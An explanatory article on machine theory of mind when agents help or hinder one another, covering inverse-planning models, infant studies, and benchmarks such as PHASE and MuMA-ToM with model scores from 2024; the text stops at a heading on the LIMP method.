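# Machine theory of mind when several agents help and hinder one another

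## Theory of mind and the problem of mixed attitudes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute percepts, beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to explain or predict their actions. A driver who sees a child chasing a ball towards the road brakes because she assumes that the child wants the ball and has not noticed the car. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

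Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then chose between two photographs. She picked the one showing the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had grasped what the person wanted, but they conceded that this experiment alone could not exclude the possibility that she had merely completed a familiar sequence of events. Tests of machines raise a similar doubt. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that some researchers attribute the successes of language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) to memorisation and shallow rules of thumb.

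Machine theory of mind is the same ability in an AI system. The field has no agreed formal definition, and Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that this has left much of the work partial and disconnected. He wants such a system to explain why people act as they do as well as predict what they will do next. A program that only extrapolates a pedestrian's path cannot give that explanation. In practice, most researchers define the ability through their tests, in which they give a model a story, a picture or a video and ask what somebody in it believes or will do. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) stresses that acting well on the answer is a further skill, because a model may work out what someone believes and still fail to speak and move suitably.

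### Beliefs about beliefs, and goals about goals

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a puppet in a psychology experiment, a character in a simulated house, or an AI model. A percept is what an agent sees or hears. A belief is what it takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A desire is what it wants, and an intention is what it plans to do given its beliefs and desires.

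A first-order belief is about the world. In the Sally-Anne test, the usual older test of first-order beliefs, Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the child or model must work out where Sally will look for it. A second-order belief is a belief about what another agent believes. *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) describes the standard example. John and Mary both see an ice-cream van in the park. Later, each learns separately that the van has gone to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. John therefore thinks that Mary thinks the van is still in the park, although both know it is at the church. Children generally understand first-order beliefs by about age four and this second-order story at six or seven.

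Goals can nest in the same way. An agent's social goal is to help or hinder another agent's goal, or to act independently of it. Such a goal has no fixed target in the world. Someone who wants to help a climber wants whatever the climber wants, so if the climber turns back, the helper's target changes too. Ullman, Baker and colleagues formalize this in *Help or Hinder* by defining the social agent's reward as the other agent's expected reward multiplied by a number ρ, minus the cost of the social agent's own action. ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and the rest of the formula is the same for both.

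An agent's attitude consists of its social goals towards the other agents in the scene. A cooperative agent wants the others to succeed, an obstructive agent wants them to fail, and an agent with a mixed attitude wants one to succeed and another to fail. A setting is uniform if every agent has the same attitude towards every other, as in a group working together.

### From percept to intention

Suppose Ruth is waiting for the last bus home. She reads a notice inside the shelter that says the bus leaves from the far side of the square tonight. Her colleague Owen arrives and stands outside the shelter with his back to the notice.

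Ruth reads the notice and sees that Owen doesn't. From these percepts she forms a first-order belief, that the bus leaves from across the square, and a second-order belief, that Owen expects it here. She wants Owen to get home, so she intends to tell him. An onlooker can predict her warning by following the same chain, but an early mistake affects every later step. Someone who didn't realize that Ruth had read the notice would have no reason to expect her to say anything. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) tests AI models on this chain. It has separate questions about the percept, the belief and the intention, so that a wrong prediction can be traced to the step where the reasoning went wrong.

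In a second version of the example, Ruth and Owen quarrelled that afternoon, and she would be glad to see him miss the bus. She has read the same notice, holds the same belief about the bus, and is just as sure that Owen has it wrong. His mistake, which led her to speak in the first version, now leads her to keep quiet and slip across the square while he is looking at his phone. In Ullman and colleagues' terms, only the sign of ρ has changed. An onlooker who assumes that people are generally helpful would infer her percepts and beliefs correctly but predict the opposite of what she does.

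Then Kate turns up and stands next to Owen. Ruth wants Kate to catch the bus and Owen to miss it. If she calls out, both of them will hear, and if she says nothing, both will be stranded. Telling people worked when she was friendly to everyone, and keeping quiet would work if she were hostile to everyone, but now she needs an act that affects the two differently. She might wait until Owen wanders off before telling Kate, or say that the bus goes "from where we lost your umbrella", which only Kate would understand.

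A mixed attitude in this sense requires at least three agents, one that holds the attitude and two that it is directed at. Mixed feelings about a single agent do not count. Bortoletto and colleagues point out that tests with only two agents can therefore cover only simple cooperation or obstruction. Most tests of helping and hindering have used two agents, although the comparison of benchmarks (standard test sets) in *SoMi-ToM* (2025) includes one on infant cognition with two or three agents.

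### One act, several explanations

So far the onlooker has known what Ruth wanted. Usually an onlooker has to infer this from her actions, which is hard because opposite motives can lead to the same act.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who puts away a book that was lying on Bob's desk. She may be hiding it from him, or she may be tidying up for him because she believes he wants it back on the shelf. If Bob wanted the book where it was, she has hindered him in both cases, but in the second she was trying to help and was mistaken about his goal. The paper names three unknowns behind any such act: what the agent believes about the physical world, what her social goal is, and what she believes the other person's goal to be. Observing a single act is rarely enough to determine all three.

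Watching Alice more closely may not help an observer work out why she put the book away. Suppose the observer initially thinks she is equally likely to be hostile and well informed or friendly and mistaken, and that in either case she would put the book away eight times in ten. Seeing her do it leaves the two explanations equally likely. Evidence about her beliefs can separate them. If Bob had just asked her where the book was, she knew he was looking for it, and mistaken help becomes hard to believe.

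An attempt to hinder can also look like help. If Ruth had thought the notice was old, she might have sent Owen across the square to mislead him, but he would have caught his bus. An observer who judged by the outcome would have called her helpful.

Very young children seem to consider what a helper knows and intends, not just the outcome. In an experiment by Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, puppets lifted doors to let another puppet reach a toy. Ten-month-old infants favoured the puppet that gave access to the preferred toy only if the door-lifters had earlier watched the other puppet choose it. The puppets lifted the doors in the same way in every condition, and only their knowledge of that choice varied. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, also tested helpers with false beliefs.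 A toy bear wanted one of two toys, each in its own box, and someone swapped the toys while the bear was away. Two rabbits then each opened a box. If the rabbits had seen the swap, 15-month-olds preferred the one that opened the box with the bear's toy in it. If they had not, the toddlers preferred the rabbit that opened the box where the toy had been, since that rabbit had apparently meant well. Woo and Spelke ran three experiments with 118 toddlers in all. They acknowledge that other evidence for an early grasp of false beliefs has often failed to replicate, and suspect that toddlers track beliefs better when those beliefs determine whether someone is being kind or unkind.

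A third person makes the inference harder still, because one act affects two people and the agent may have cared about only one of them. Ruth's silence at the bus stop strands both Owen and Kate. She may be hostile to Owen and have accepted that Kate would be stranded too, or the reverse. She may also dislike both, or she may never have read the notice.

### Counting the relations

In a group of n agents, an observer might have to tell apart 3^(n(n−1)) patterns of help and hindrance. There are n(n−1) ordered pairs of agents, and the first agent in each pair can have any of three social goals toward the second. The order matters because Ruth may be hindering Owen while Owen is trying to help Ruth.

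| Agents | Ordered pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns if all are known to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 729 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 531,441 | 1 |

An observer who knows that the setting is uniform, but not which social goal everyone shares, has only three patterns to consider, however large the group.

The count leaves out what the agents believe about one another. Suppose each of three agents knows its own two social goals and has one definite guess about the other four goals in the group. Each agent then has 81 possible guesses, and combining all three agents' guesses with the 729 actual patterns of goals gives 3^18, or about 387 million, situations. The count also assumes that goals are fixed. If the three agents may change their goals once, there are 729 possible patterns before the change and 729 after it, which makes 531,441 histories, the same as the number of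 patterns for four agents whose goals never change.

These figures measure how much could be uncertain, but they are a poor measure of how hard a given scene is. Most of the patterns are unlikely in any real group, where friends tend to share friends, and a single remark can rule out thousands of them. More importantly, an experimenter can simply tell the model what an agent wants. Bortoletto and colleagues state the agent's attitude in their prompts, so the model only has to work out what follows from it. If a model fails at that, the number of possible patterns cannot be the reason.

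### Speech and shared space

Speech gives the observer evidence about minds that movement alone would not, as Bob's question about the book did. But what a speaker says can be false, either because she is lying or because she is mistaken, and the observer cannot tell which from the listener's later failure to find the bus.

An utterance can also reach people the speaker did not intend it for. Owen may overhear what Ruth tells Kate, or Kate may act as a relay, an agent who passes information on to a third agent. When Ruth decides what to tell Kate, she must therefore consider her own attitude to each of them, how Kate feels about Owen, and whether the two will meet before the bus leaves. If Kate is likely to help Owen, telling her amounts to telling him later. In a wholly friendly group, the same relay would be harmless or even welcome, and an observer who overlooked it would usually still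 predict correctly that Ruth speaks up.

In a shared space, who can see, hear or reach whom changes with every move. If Owen usually stands beside Kate, for example, someone can speak to her privately only while he is away buying a coffee. If he sees them talking but cannot hear the words, he knows that Kate has learned something but not what. An observer has to keep a separate record for each person and update it after each step.

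A written story can contain all of this, but its author has already picked out much of what the reader would otherwise have to notice. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) therefore called for tests that treat the language model as an agent located in a physical environment and taking part in the social interaction, because people also infer mental states from gaze, gesture and action.

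### Is the mixture itself hard?

Psychologists met a similar puzzle with second-order beliefs, which children learn to reason about roughly two years after first-order ones. One explanation was that until then they lack the concept that one mental state can contain another. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan suspected that the standard test story was too long and complicated. They gave a shorter one, with fewer characters and episodes, to 12 autistic participants and 12 with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had passed a first-order test. Seven of the first group and eight of the second answered the second-order belief question correctly both times. In an earlier study with the standard story, none of ten autistic participants could answer correctly. The groups were small, and the new story differed from the old in several ways at once, including the wording of the question. Still, the result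 suggests that much of what had looked like a missing concept was difficulty keeping track of the story.

A model may do worse on scenes with mixed attitudes because the mixture itself is hard for it, or because these scenes contain more of what is hard anyway. They need a third agent and often include private remarks, relayed messages and second-order beliefs, any of which could cause errors even if all the agents were friendly to one another.

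## Inferring help and hindrance from movement alone

Viewers of films of moving shapes have only the movements to go by, so a mistake about who is helping whom cannot come from losing track of a conversation. Heider and Simmel made the best-known film of this kind for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), using cardboard cut-outs on a lit glass plate. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) quotes the reaction "That nasty big triangle!" and says that viewers almost inevitably see the shapes as agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.

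Psychologists have explained such impressions in two ways. People may associate visual cues, such as one shape closing in on another, with a kind of interaction. Or they may infer each shape's goal by asking which goal would explain its movements. The two explanations usually predict the same impression, but they can differ. For example, a fleeing shape may run straight at its pursuer because the only exit is behind the pursuer. An observer who relied on distance alone would think the shape was trying to reach the pursuer.

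### Infants and the hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, tested whether babies make judgements of this kind. In their experiment a puppet tries and fails to climb a steep hill. One character bumps it up the slope and another bumps it down. Infants of six and ten months watched these events repeatedly and then tended to reach for the helper. Critics suggested that the babies simply liked seeing the climber bounce when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*, answered that the preference depends on whether the climber gazes towards its goal, which bouncing would not explain.

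The ManyBabies project then repeated the hill study with infants in many laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports evidence against the preference for helpers. The effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, appears later in development, or does not exist.

This weakens the claim that babies favour helpers, but it leaves open whether they can tell helping from hindering, since a baby might see the difference and not care. The experiments with doors and with rabbits used other scenes, so the failure with the hill scene does not refute them. But they also rely on a young child's preference for one character over another, so they deserve somewhat less confidence than before. Adults' ability to make these judgements is not in dispute, and the models below are meant to explain it.

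### Inverse planning, step by step

Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what somebody did and works out the goal. An observer first lists the goals the agent might have and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the agent moved. For each goal, the observer then works out how an agent with that goal would probably act in this particular place, with its walls and obstacles. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the actions that the agent actually took:

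P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives probabilities that add up to one.

The last term requires an assumption about how well agents plan. Ullman and colleagues assume that they usually, but not always, choose the best action open to them:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

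The value includes rewards that the action will bring later. An agent with a high β rarely errs, and one with a β of zero moves at random.

The value accounts for helping and hindering because a social agent's reward is ρ times the other agent's expected reward, minus the cost of acting. As at the bus stop, ρ is positive for helpers and negative for hinderers, and its size is how much the agent cares about the other relative to its own effort. Any movement that raises the other agent's expected reward counts as help, whether it is pushing that agent along, clearing a boulder out of the way or stepping aside. To work out that expected reward, the social agent must predict what the other will do, so the observer has to model one agent who is modelling another.

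In an invented example, a grid has two rooms joined by a doorway. The value of β and the costs of moving and standing still are Ullman and colleagues' settings, and the other numbers are illustrative. An agent called Small wants to reach a flower in the right-hand room but has stalled in the left-hand one. A bigger agent, Large, can push Small along or block its way. Large starts in the right-hand room, two squares from the doorway, with a tree behind it. The observer knows what Small wants and considers Large equally likely to want to help Small, hinder it or reach the tree.

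Large takes two steps and reaches the doorway. A helper would go this way to get behind Small and push it towards the flower, and a hinderer would go this way to shut Small in. Suppose that either would take each step with probability 0.8, and that an agent who wanted the tree would do so with probability 0.1. The probability of the two steps is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if Large is helping, 0.64 if it is hindering and 0.01 if it wants the tree. The observer can nearly rule out the tree, but helping and hindering are equally likely.

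Now Large either walks on into the left-hand room or stands still in the doorway. In this example, Small can expect 3 points if Large walks on and 1 point if Large stands still. Large loses 1 point for taking a step and 0.1 for standing still. To a helper with ρ = 1, walking on is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and standing still is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. To a hinderer with ρ = −1, walking on is worth −3 − 1 = −4 and standing still is worth −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. With β = 2 and no other moves available, a helper would stand still about 10% of the time and a hinderer 99.7% of the time. For an agent who wants the tree, the assumed probability of each move is 0.1.

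| Large's goal | Before any move | After two steps | If Large then stands still | If Large then walks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Small | 33.3% | 49.6% | 9% | over 99% |
| Hinder Small | 33.3% | 49.6% | 91% | under 1% |
| Reach the tree | 33.3% | 0.8% | under 1% | under 1% |

Walking on is stronger evidence than standing still. Even a helper will sometimes stand still because it takes little effort, but a hinderer has no reason to spend effort on a step that benefits Small.

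### A contest with visual cues

Ullman and colleagues tested this model on 20 adults, using 24 short animations of a Large and a Small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. Half of the mazes also had a boulder that Large could move. Participants watched four versions of each animation, three of which ended early, for 96 clips in all. After each clip they chose Large's goal from four options: the flower, the tree, helping Small or hindering Small. Many of the shortened clips were deliberately ambiguous. In one animation, Large passes over both the flower and the tree, so either could be its goal, and it doesn't move down and block Small's path until the eighth frame.

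The rival model predicted people's answers from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the two agents and whether Large had moved closer to the flower. It used no planning. Ullman and colleagues fitted the weight of each cue to the participants' average answers. The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and those answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
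|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model was slightly better than inverse planning at telling whether the large agent wanted the flower or the tree. It was as good at separating social goals from object goals, probably because an agent with a social goal tends to move away from the objects. But it failed to distinguish helping from hindering, and gave the two roughly equal probability in many clips where people were sure of one or the other. Its weights also generalized poorly to new mazes. When the model was fitted on the mazes without a boulder, its correlation with people's answers on the boulder mazes was only 0.42. When it was fitted on the boulder mazes and tested on the others, the correlation was 0.36.

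By the end of the full animations, people and the inverse-planning model favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios, but they sometimes disagreed earlier on. In one scenario, Small is already beside the entrance to the flower's room when Large gives it a push and walks off. People took the push as a clear sign of helping. Under the model it was not clear evidence, because Small hardly needed the push and Large could have saved itself the effort. People apparently give credit for a gesture that makes little difference. They also help others towards goals they think will probably never be reached, and Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not cover this.

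The comparison also favored inverse planning more than the table shows. Ullman and colleagues chose the range of ρ and of the other reward settings to fit the animations well, and they picked a fairly simple set of cues for the competing visual model. The experiment rules out those ten cues as an explanation of how people tell help from hindrance, but a better visual model might still succeed.

### PHASE and the physics of helping

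In the maze, agents jumped from square to square and Large's moves never failed. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is a more demanding test made of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel, each lasting 10 to 25 seconds. Two agents move through a continuous space with walls, four landmarks and up to two objects, and a physics engine (software that calculates forces and collisions) determines what happens when they push, pull or bump into something. The agents differ in size and strength and see only a cone-shaped area in front of them. One agent may be too weak to move a ball until the other joins in, or too large to fit past a barrier.

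Each agent receives either a physical goal, such as taking the blue ball to the green landmark, or the goal of helping or hindering the other. Its reward is

(1 − |α|) × reward from its own goal + α × reward from the other's goal − cost of acting

where α is 1 for a helper, −1 for a hinderer and 0 for an agent that pursues its own goal. For helpers and hinderers the first term is zero, so they have no other aim in life. The agents also know each other's goals. Netanyahu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the simulation manageable, but it excludes well-meant mistakes such as Alice's, who tidied away a book that Bob wanted on his desk.

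A model has to infer each agent's goal and whether the two agents are friendly, adversarial or neutral. Netanyahu and colleagues' own model, SIMPLE, does this by inverse planning that accounts for physics. Each hypothesis consists of both agents' goals, the two values of α and the agents' strengths. SIMPLE runs a simulation under each hypothesis it considers and compares the resulting paths with those in the video. The probability of a hypothesis falls exponentially as the distance between the paths grows. Because there are far too many hypotheses to try them all, SIMPLE starts with 15 guesses, based partly on simple cues such as which landmark an object ended up near. It then improves them over six rounds, concentrating on stretches of the video that a simulation failed to match.

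Netanyahu and colleagues compared it, on 100 test videos, with two neural networks built to recognise group activities. Most of the test videos had layouts absent from the training videos.

| | Goals correct | Relations correct |
|---|---|---|
| People (most common answer) | 97% | 99% |
| SIMPLE | 87% | 88% |
| Actor Relation Graph network | 48.5% | 61% |
| Two-level recurrent network | 40.5% | 77% |

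In a second task, models received the first five seconds of a video and predicted the agents' paths over the next five. SIMPLE's average error was just over half that of two other neural networks. All three made larger errors on friendly and adversarial pairs than on pairs that ignored each other.

### Is simulation necessary?

Ullman and colleagues' experiment had left open the possibility of a better visual model, and Malik and Isik (2023) built one in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*. Their network, SocialGNN, represents each frame of a video as a graph. The agents and objects are points with a position, speed and size, and a line joins any two that are touching. The network combines these graphs over time and labels the two agents' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial, without representing goals or using a planner or physics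 engine.

Malik and Isik trained it on the judgements of 308 people, which differed from PHASE's settings. In 296 of the 500 videos, neither agent had the goal of helping or hindering the other, but the most common human rating was "friendly" for 80 of these videos and "adversarial" for 120. Two agents who each want the ball at the green landmark will carry it there together and look like friends. If they want it at different landmarks, they will fight over it, even though neither has the goal of hindering the other. People rating a relationship may therefore be describing whether the agents' goals are compatible, rather than what either agent wants for the other.

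On the standard set of PHASE videos, SocialGNN predicted people's ratings better than SIMPLE did, and almost as well as people agreed with one another. On 100 videos with new layouts and new kinds of goals, SIMPLE did better, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power. A similar network without SocialGNN's graph did worse, even when Malik and Isik gave it a list of which things were touching. Removing the links between agents and objects also hurt SocialGNN's performance, so who is holding the ball seems to matter as well as who is touching whom.

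Malik and Isik concluded that people can make complex social judgements without an explicit model of minds and physics. Their results support this for the choice between three labels. SocialGNN did not have to output either agent's goal, and unlike SIMPLE, it was trained on human ratings.

All five of PHASE's creators worked with two new colleagues on *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They modified SocialGNN to name both agents' goals, from a list of 36, as well as their relation. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model (one that takes images or video as well as text) that Google released in 2025 and has since superseded. For comparison, 200 people judged the same test videos. Individual participants got 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations right. These figures are lower than those in the 2021 study because that study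 scored only the most common answer to each video.

SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, and every alternative scored below 0.6. The most informative videos showed agents competing, for instance by dragging the same ball towards different landmarks. The modified SocialGNN misclassified the relation in all of these videos, usually as collaboration. Two agents in a tug-of-war hold the same object and move together, much as two agents carrying it would. SIMPLE recognised the relation in 91% of these videos, because a shared destination would not produce such jerky, conflicting movements. Gemini also did poorly on competing agents.

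SIMPLE correctly identified only 59% of the competing agents' goals, compared with 76% for people, and often misclassified rivalry as deliberate obstruction. In one video, a green agent steals a blue ball from a red agent to take the ball to its own landmark. SIMPLE detected the conflict but assigned much of the probability to the green agent wanting to keep the ball away from the red agent's landmark.

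These percentages correspond to only 10 of 11 videos and 13 of 22 goals, so one or two videos could shift them noticeably. The network's complete failure on the relation is also hard to reconcile with its good performance in 2023, when the ratings it had to predict included many contests of this sort. Retraining it to name goals at the same time may have made it worse at relations. A firmer finding is that networks that map movement directly to labels did much worse on goals than on relations. A version of inverse planning without physics had the same weakness. It identified that two agents were ignoring each other, but named only 35% of such agents' goals correctly because it could not account for whether an agent was strong enough to move a given ball.

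People may well do both. Researchers from the two groups jointly scanned the brains of 25 adults watching PHASE videos (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*). In both a region for social perception and a region for reasoning about minds, each model explained some activity that the other did not. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match activity in the first region and SIMPLE to match activity in the second. An exploratory analysis suggested that the match to SocialGNN peaked in the early to middle part of a video, while the match to SIMPLE built up towards the end. This timing difference was statistically clear only in the region for social perception. If it holds up, a viewer gets a quick impression of friend or foe from the movements and works out the reasons more slowly.

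The computation needed for physics simulation is a practical obstacle for machines. Some later systems, including one from the MuMA-ToM project, combine inverse planning with language models instead of a physics engine.

### Three hunters

When there are three or more agents, one can cooperate with another to compete against a third. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2019) extended inverse planning to this case by having the observer infer which agents are on the same team.

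Shum and colleagues describe teams with three operations. In joint planning, several agents act as if a single mind controlled them all and maximised their combined reward. In best response, one agent maximises its own reward, given what it expects the others to do. Replacement treats agents whose plans are known as predictable parts of the environment, like a door that opens every ten seconds. Suppose A believes that B and C are working together against it. To predict what A will do, the observer works out B and C's joint plan, uses replacement to treat them as following that plan, and finds A's best response. Shum and colleagues call the resulting structures Composable Team Hierarchies, because the operations can be stacked in any order and to any depth.

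To test the idea, they showed 37 people nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone, for one point. A stag is worth 20 points, split among the hunters who catch it, but at least two hunters must step onto its square at the same time, and it runs from any hunter who comes near. The first catch, stag or hare, ends the game. At three moments in each scene, participants rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. The model judged the same pairs at the same moments, using inverse planning over possible teams.

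A single move often revealed the team, and the model's judgements followed people's closely. Both sets of judgements also changed at the same points, for example when B and C seem to be closing in on a stag but C turns aside at the last moment and takes a hare, or when A follows B towards a stag and then goes back for a hare. In some scenes, though, people recognised a team sooner than the model did. Shum and colleagues had given every team structure the same prior probability, and when they raised the prior for cooperation, the model's judgements came closer to people's. People seem to expect cooperation from the start, which speeds up their judgements in a friendly group but slows them in an unfriendly one.

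Shum and colleagues did not compare their model with a cue-based one, as the maze study did. Hunters have to converge on a stag to catch it, so a model that only tracked which hunters were heading for the same place might have done nearly as well. The researchers planned later scenes with doors and physical blocking, where that method would fail.

Assuming that agents form teams makes the problem much smaller. Three hunters can form one team of three, a pair and a loner in three different ways, or no team at all. Ignoring how deeply each hunter reasons about the others, that makes five arrangements, compared with 729 possible patterns of help and hindrance among three agents. Most of what the assumption excludes are attitudes that people do have. B and C can work together against A, but only as far as this brings them more reward. The model cannot represent B wanting A to fail for its own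 sake, and Shum and colleagues say that disliking and punishing are hard to capture in its current form.

A hunter who takes a hare gains one point and may deprive the other two of a stag worth ten points to each. The model treats that hunter as acting alone, whether it wanted the hare or wanted to spoil the hunt. A hunter who spent the whole game chasing the stag away from the others, and caught nothing, would fit no team structure, so the model could explain its behaviour only as bad planning.

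Ullman and colleagues' formula could represent a mixed attitude by giving an agent a separate weight for each of the others. Suppose Ruth at the bus stop has a weight of +1 for Kate and −1 for Owen, and that catching the bus is worth one point to either of them. Calling out to both is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to her, the same as saying nothing. A hint that only Kate understands is worth 1, minus the effort of thinking of it. The arithmetic is no harder than for a helper or a hinderer, but an observer who allows such weights for everyone can no longer use the shortcut that teams provided, and must consider all 729 patterns again.

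## Two people in a household: MuMA-ToM and the LIMP method

MuMA-ToM tests judgments about who is helping whom using scenes in furnished apartments, rather than mazes or moving shapes. The scenes show two simulated people who handle objects and often talk. Shi and colleagues made 225 scenes and wrote 900 questions about them, each with three options, so random guessing would score 33%. The questions are split equally among one person's beliefs about the physical world, her social goal, and what she thinks the other person's goal is. Unlike the shapes in PHASE, the two people do not know each other's goals, so they can make well-meant mistakes.

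### Building a scene

The apartments come from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. For each scene, a program places the objects, gives both people a goal such as finding or moving something, and sets their initial beliefs, which may be false. It also determines whether one person will help the other, hinder them or act independently. A planning algorithm then generates each person's actions.

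In 150 of the scenes, the two people talk. If they are in the same room and one is unsure enough about where an object is, that person asks the other. A helper says where she believes the object is, and a hinderer gives an answer that contradicts her own belief. Because either may be mistaken, a helper sometimes sends the other person to the wrong place, and a hinderer sometimes sends him to the right one.

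In the other 75 scenes, nobody speaks. The two people want the same object in different places, and after one puts it down, the other moves it.

A model needs both video and text to follow a MuMA-ToM scene. In scenes with talk, the text contains the conversation and the video shows what the two people do. In silent scenes, the text describes one person's actions and the video shows the other's. An earlier household test, MMToM-QA, covered the whole activity in both video and text, which made it hard to tell what a model had learned from each. The MuMA-ToM scenes are also short, averaging about 36 seconds of video and 136 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, so a model is unlikely to fail merely because it lost track of a long story.

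### Two unknowns fixed, one left open

In one scene, John asks Mary whether she knows where the beer is. She tells him that she found one on the coffee table in the living room, and the video shows him finding it there. Mary may have known where the beer was and helped him. She may also have tried to mislead him while wrongly believing that the beer was somewhere else. An answer like hers can come about in four ways:

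| Mary wants to | She believes what she says | John finds the beer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Yes | Yes | Successful help |
| Help | Yes | No | Failed help |
| Hinder | No | No | Successful hindrance |
| Hinder | No | Yes | Accidental help |

An onlooker sees only whether John finds the beer, and either outcome fits two rows of the table. As with Alice and the book on Bob's desk, the onlooker faces three unknowns, one for each type of question. Shi and colleagues therefore settle two of them and ask about the third.

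Mary learns what John wants from his question, so we know her belief about his goal. The test question then specifies her social goal. If she has been trying to hinder John, where is she *least* likely to have believed the beer was: on the coffee table, in a kitchen cabinet or in the fridge? A hinderer names a place where she thinks the beer is not, so the answer is the coffee table.

Questions about social goals instead include what a person believes. In another scene, Jessica tells Michael that the beer is in the fridge, but it isn't there. The question includes the assumption that Jessica knows what is in the fridge. This rules out an honest mistake, so she was probably hindering him.

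In questions about beliefs about goals, each option pairs a person's belief about someone else's goal with a social goal, such as helping or hindering. For example, David puts a book on the desk in the bedroom, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. No one can tell from this what David wanted or whether Sarah meant well, but only one option makes sense, which is that she thought he wanted the book on the coffee table and moved it there to help him. In the second option, she moved it to help him although she thought it was already where he wanted it. In the third, she put it on the coffee table to hinder him although she thought he wanted it there.

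These assumptions give each question a definite answer, but they make the task easier than the one an onlooker normally faces. For example, nobody at the scene would have told Michael that Jessica knew what was in the fridge.

### What the models of 2024 scored

Eighteen people answered a random sample of 90 questions, with three people per question. Their average score was 93.5%. The table compares them with some of the models that Shi and colleagues tested in 2024, all of which now have more capable successors.

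| | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 93.6% | 37.2% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| VideoLlama 2 7B | 70.1% | 45.6% | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 70.2% | 43.2% | 17.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.9% | 33.0% | 41.4% | 42.7% |

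Belief questions were the easiest for every model. On social goals, the best of these models scored 45.6%, less than the roughly 50% someone would have scored by guessing at random between "helping" and "hindering". Shi and colleagues balanced those two among the correct answers, so the third option, "indifferent", can rarely have been correct.

Two of the scores for beliefs about goals are below the chance level of 33%. The smaller LLaVA model got 17.9%, which is too low to be bad luck over 300 questions, so it must have been biased toward a particular kind of wrong answer.

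Asking the models to think step by step did not help overall, and GPT-4o's score fell from 50.6% to 45.2%. Further training on household videos lowered VideoLlama 2's score from 51.1% to 37.3%. But that training taught the model to describe actions and included no questions about anyone's mind, so the drop is weak evidence about whether training on such questions would work.

### Deliberate hindering and failed help

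Shi and colleagues found that most models could answer belief questions when the question assumed the speaker was helping, but consistently struggled when it assumed she was hindering. The models had even more trouble with hindering on the other two types of question. They often failed to distinguish someone who was deliberately misleading another person from someone who was trying to help but had a false belief.

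Gemini 1.5 Pro made this kind of error in the scene with Jessica and Michael. It had to choose Jessica's least likely social goal, given that she knew what was in the fridge. The right answer was helping. Gemini chose hindering, and its explanation was that she had told Michael where the beer was and had done nothing to stop him from going there. Shi and colleagues conclude that Gemini treats any answer to a request for information as help, even if the answer is false.

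However, Gemini's explanation also refers to Jessica showing no disappointment "when he finds it", although Michael never found the beer. If Gemini misread the video as showing that he did, Jessica's statement would have matched its account of events, and helping would have been a reasonable conclusion. The example may therefore combine a mistake about what happened with a mistake about motives.

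The wording of the questions may also play a part. If Mary is helping, she most likely believes that the beer is in the place she names. If she is hindering, she might believe it is in either of the other two places, so a question about her belief has a single right answer only if it is about the *least* likely place. Belief questions that assume hindering will tend to use this negative wording, which could confuse even a model that identifies the motive correctly.

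This pattern would also let a model take a shortcut and pick the place Mary named, since that is the right answer in both cases. LLaVA 34B may have done this. It scored 93.6% on belief questions but only 37.2% on social goals. The belief score is hard to reconcile with a general failure to understand hindering, unless few of the belief questions assumed hindering.

### How LIMP works

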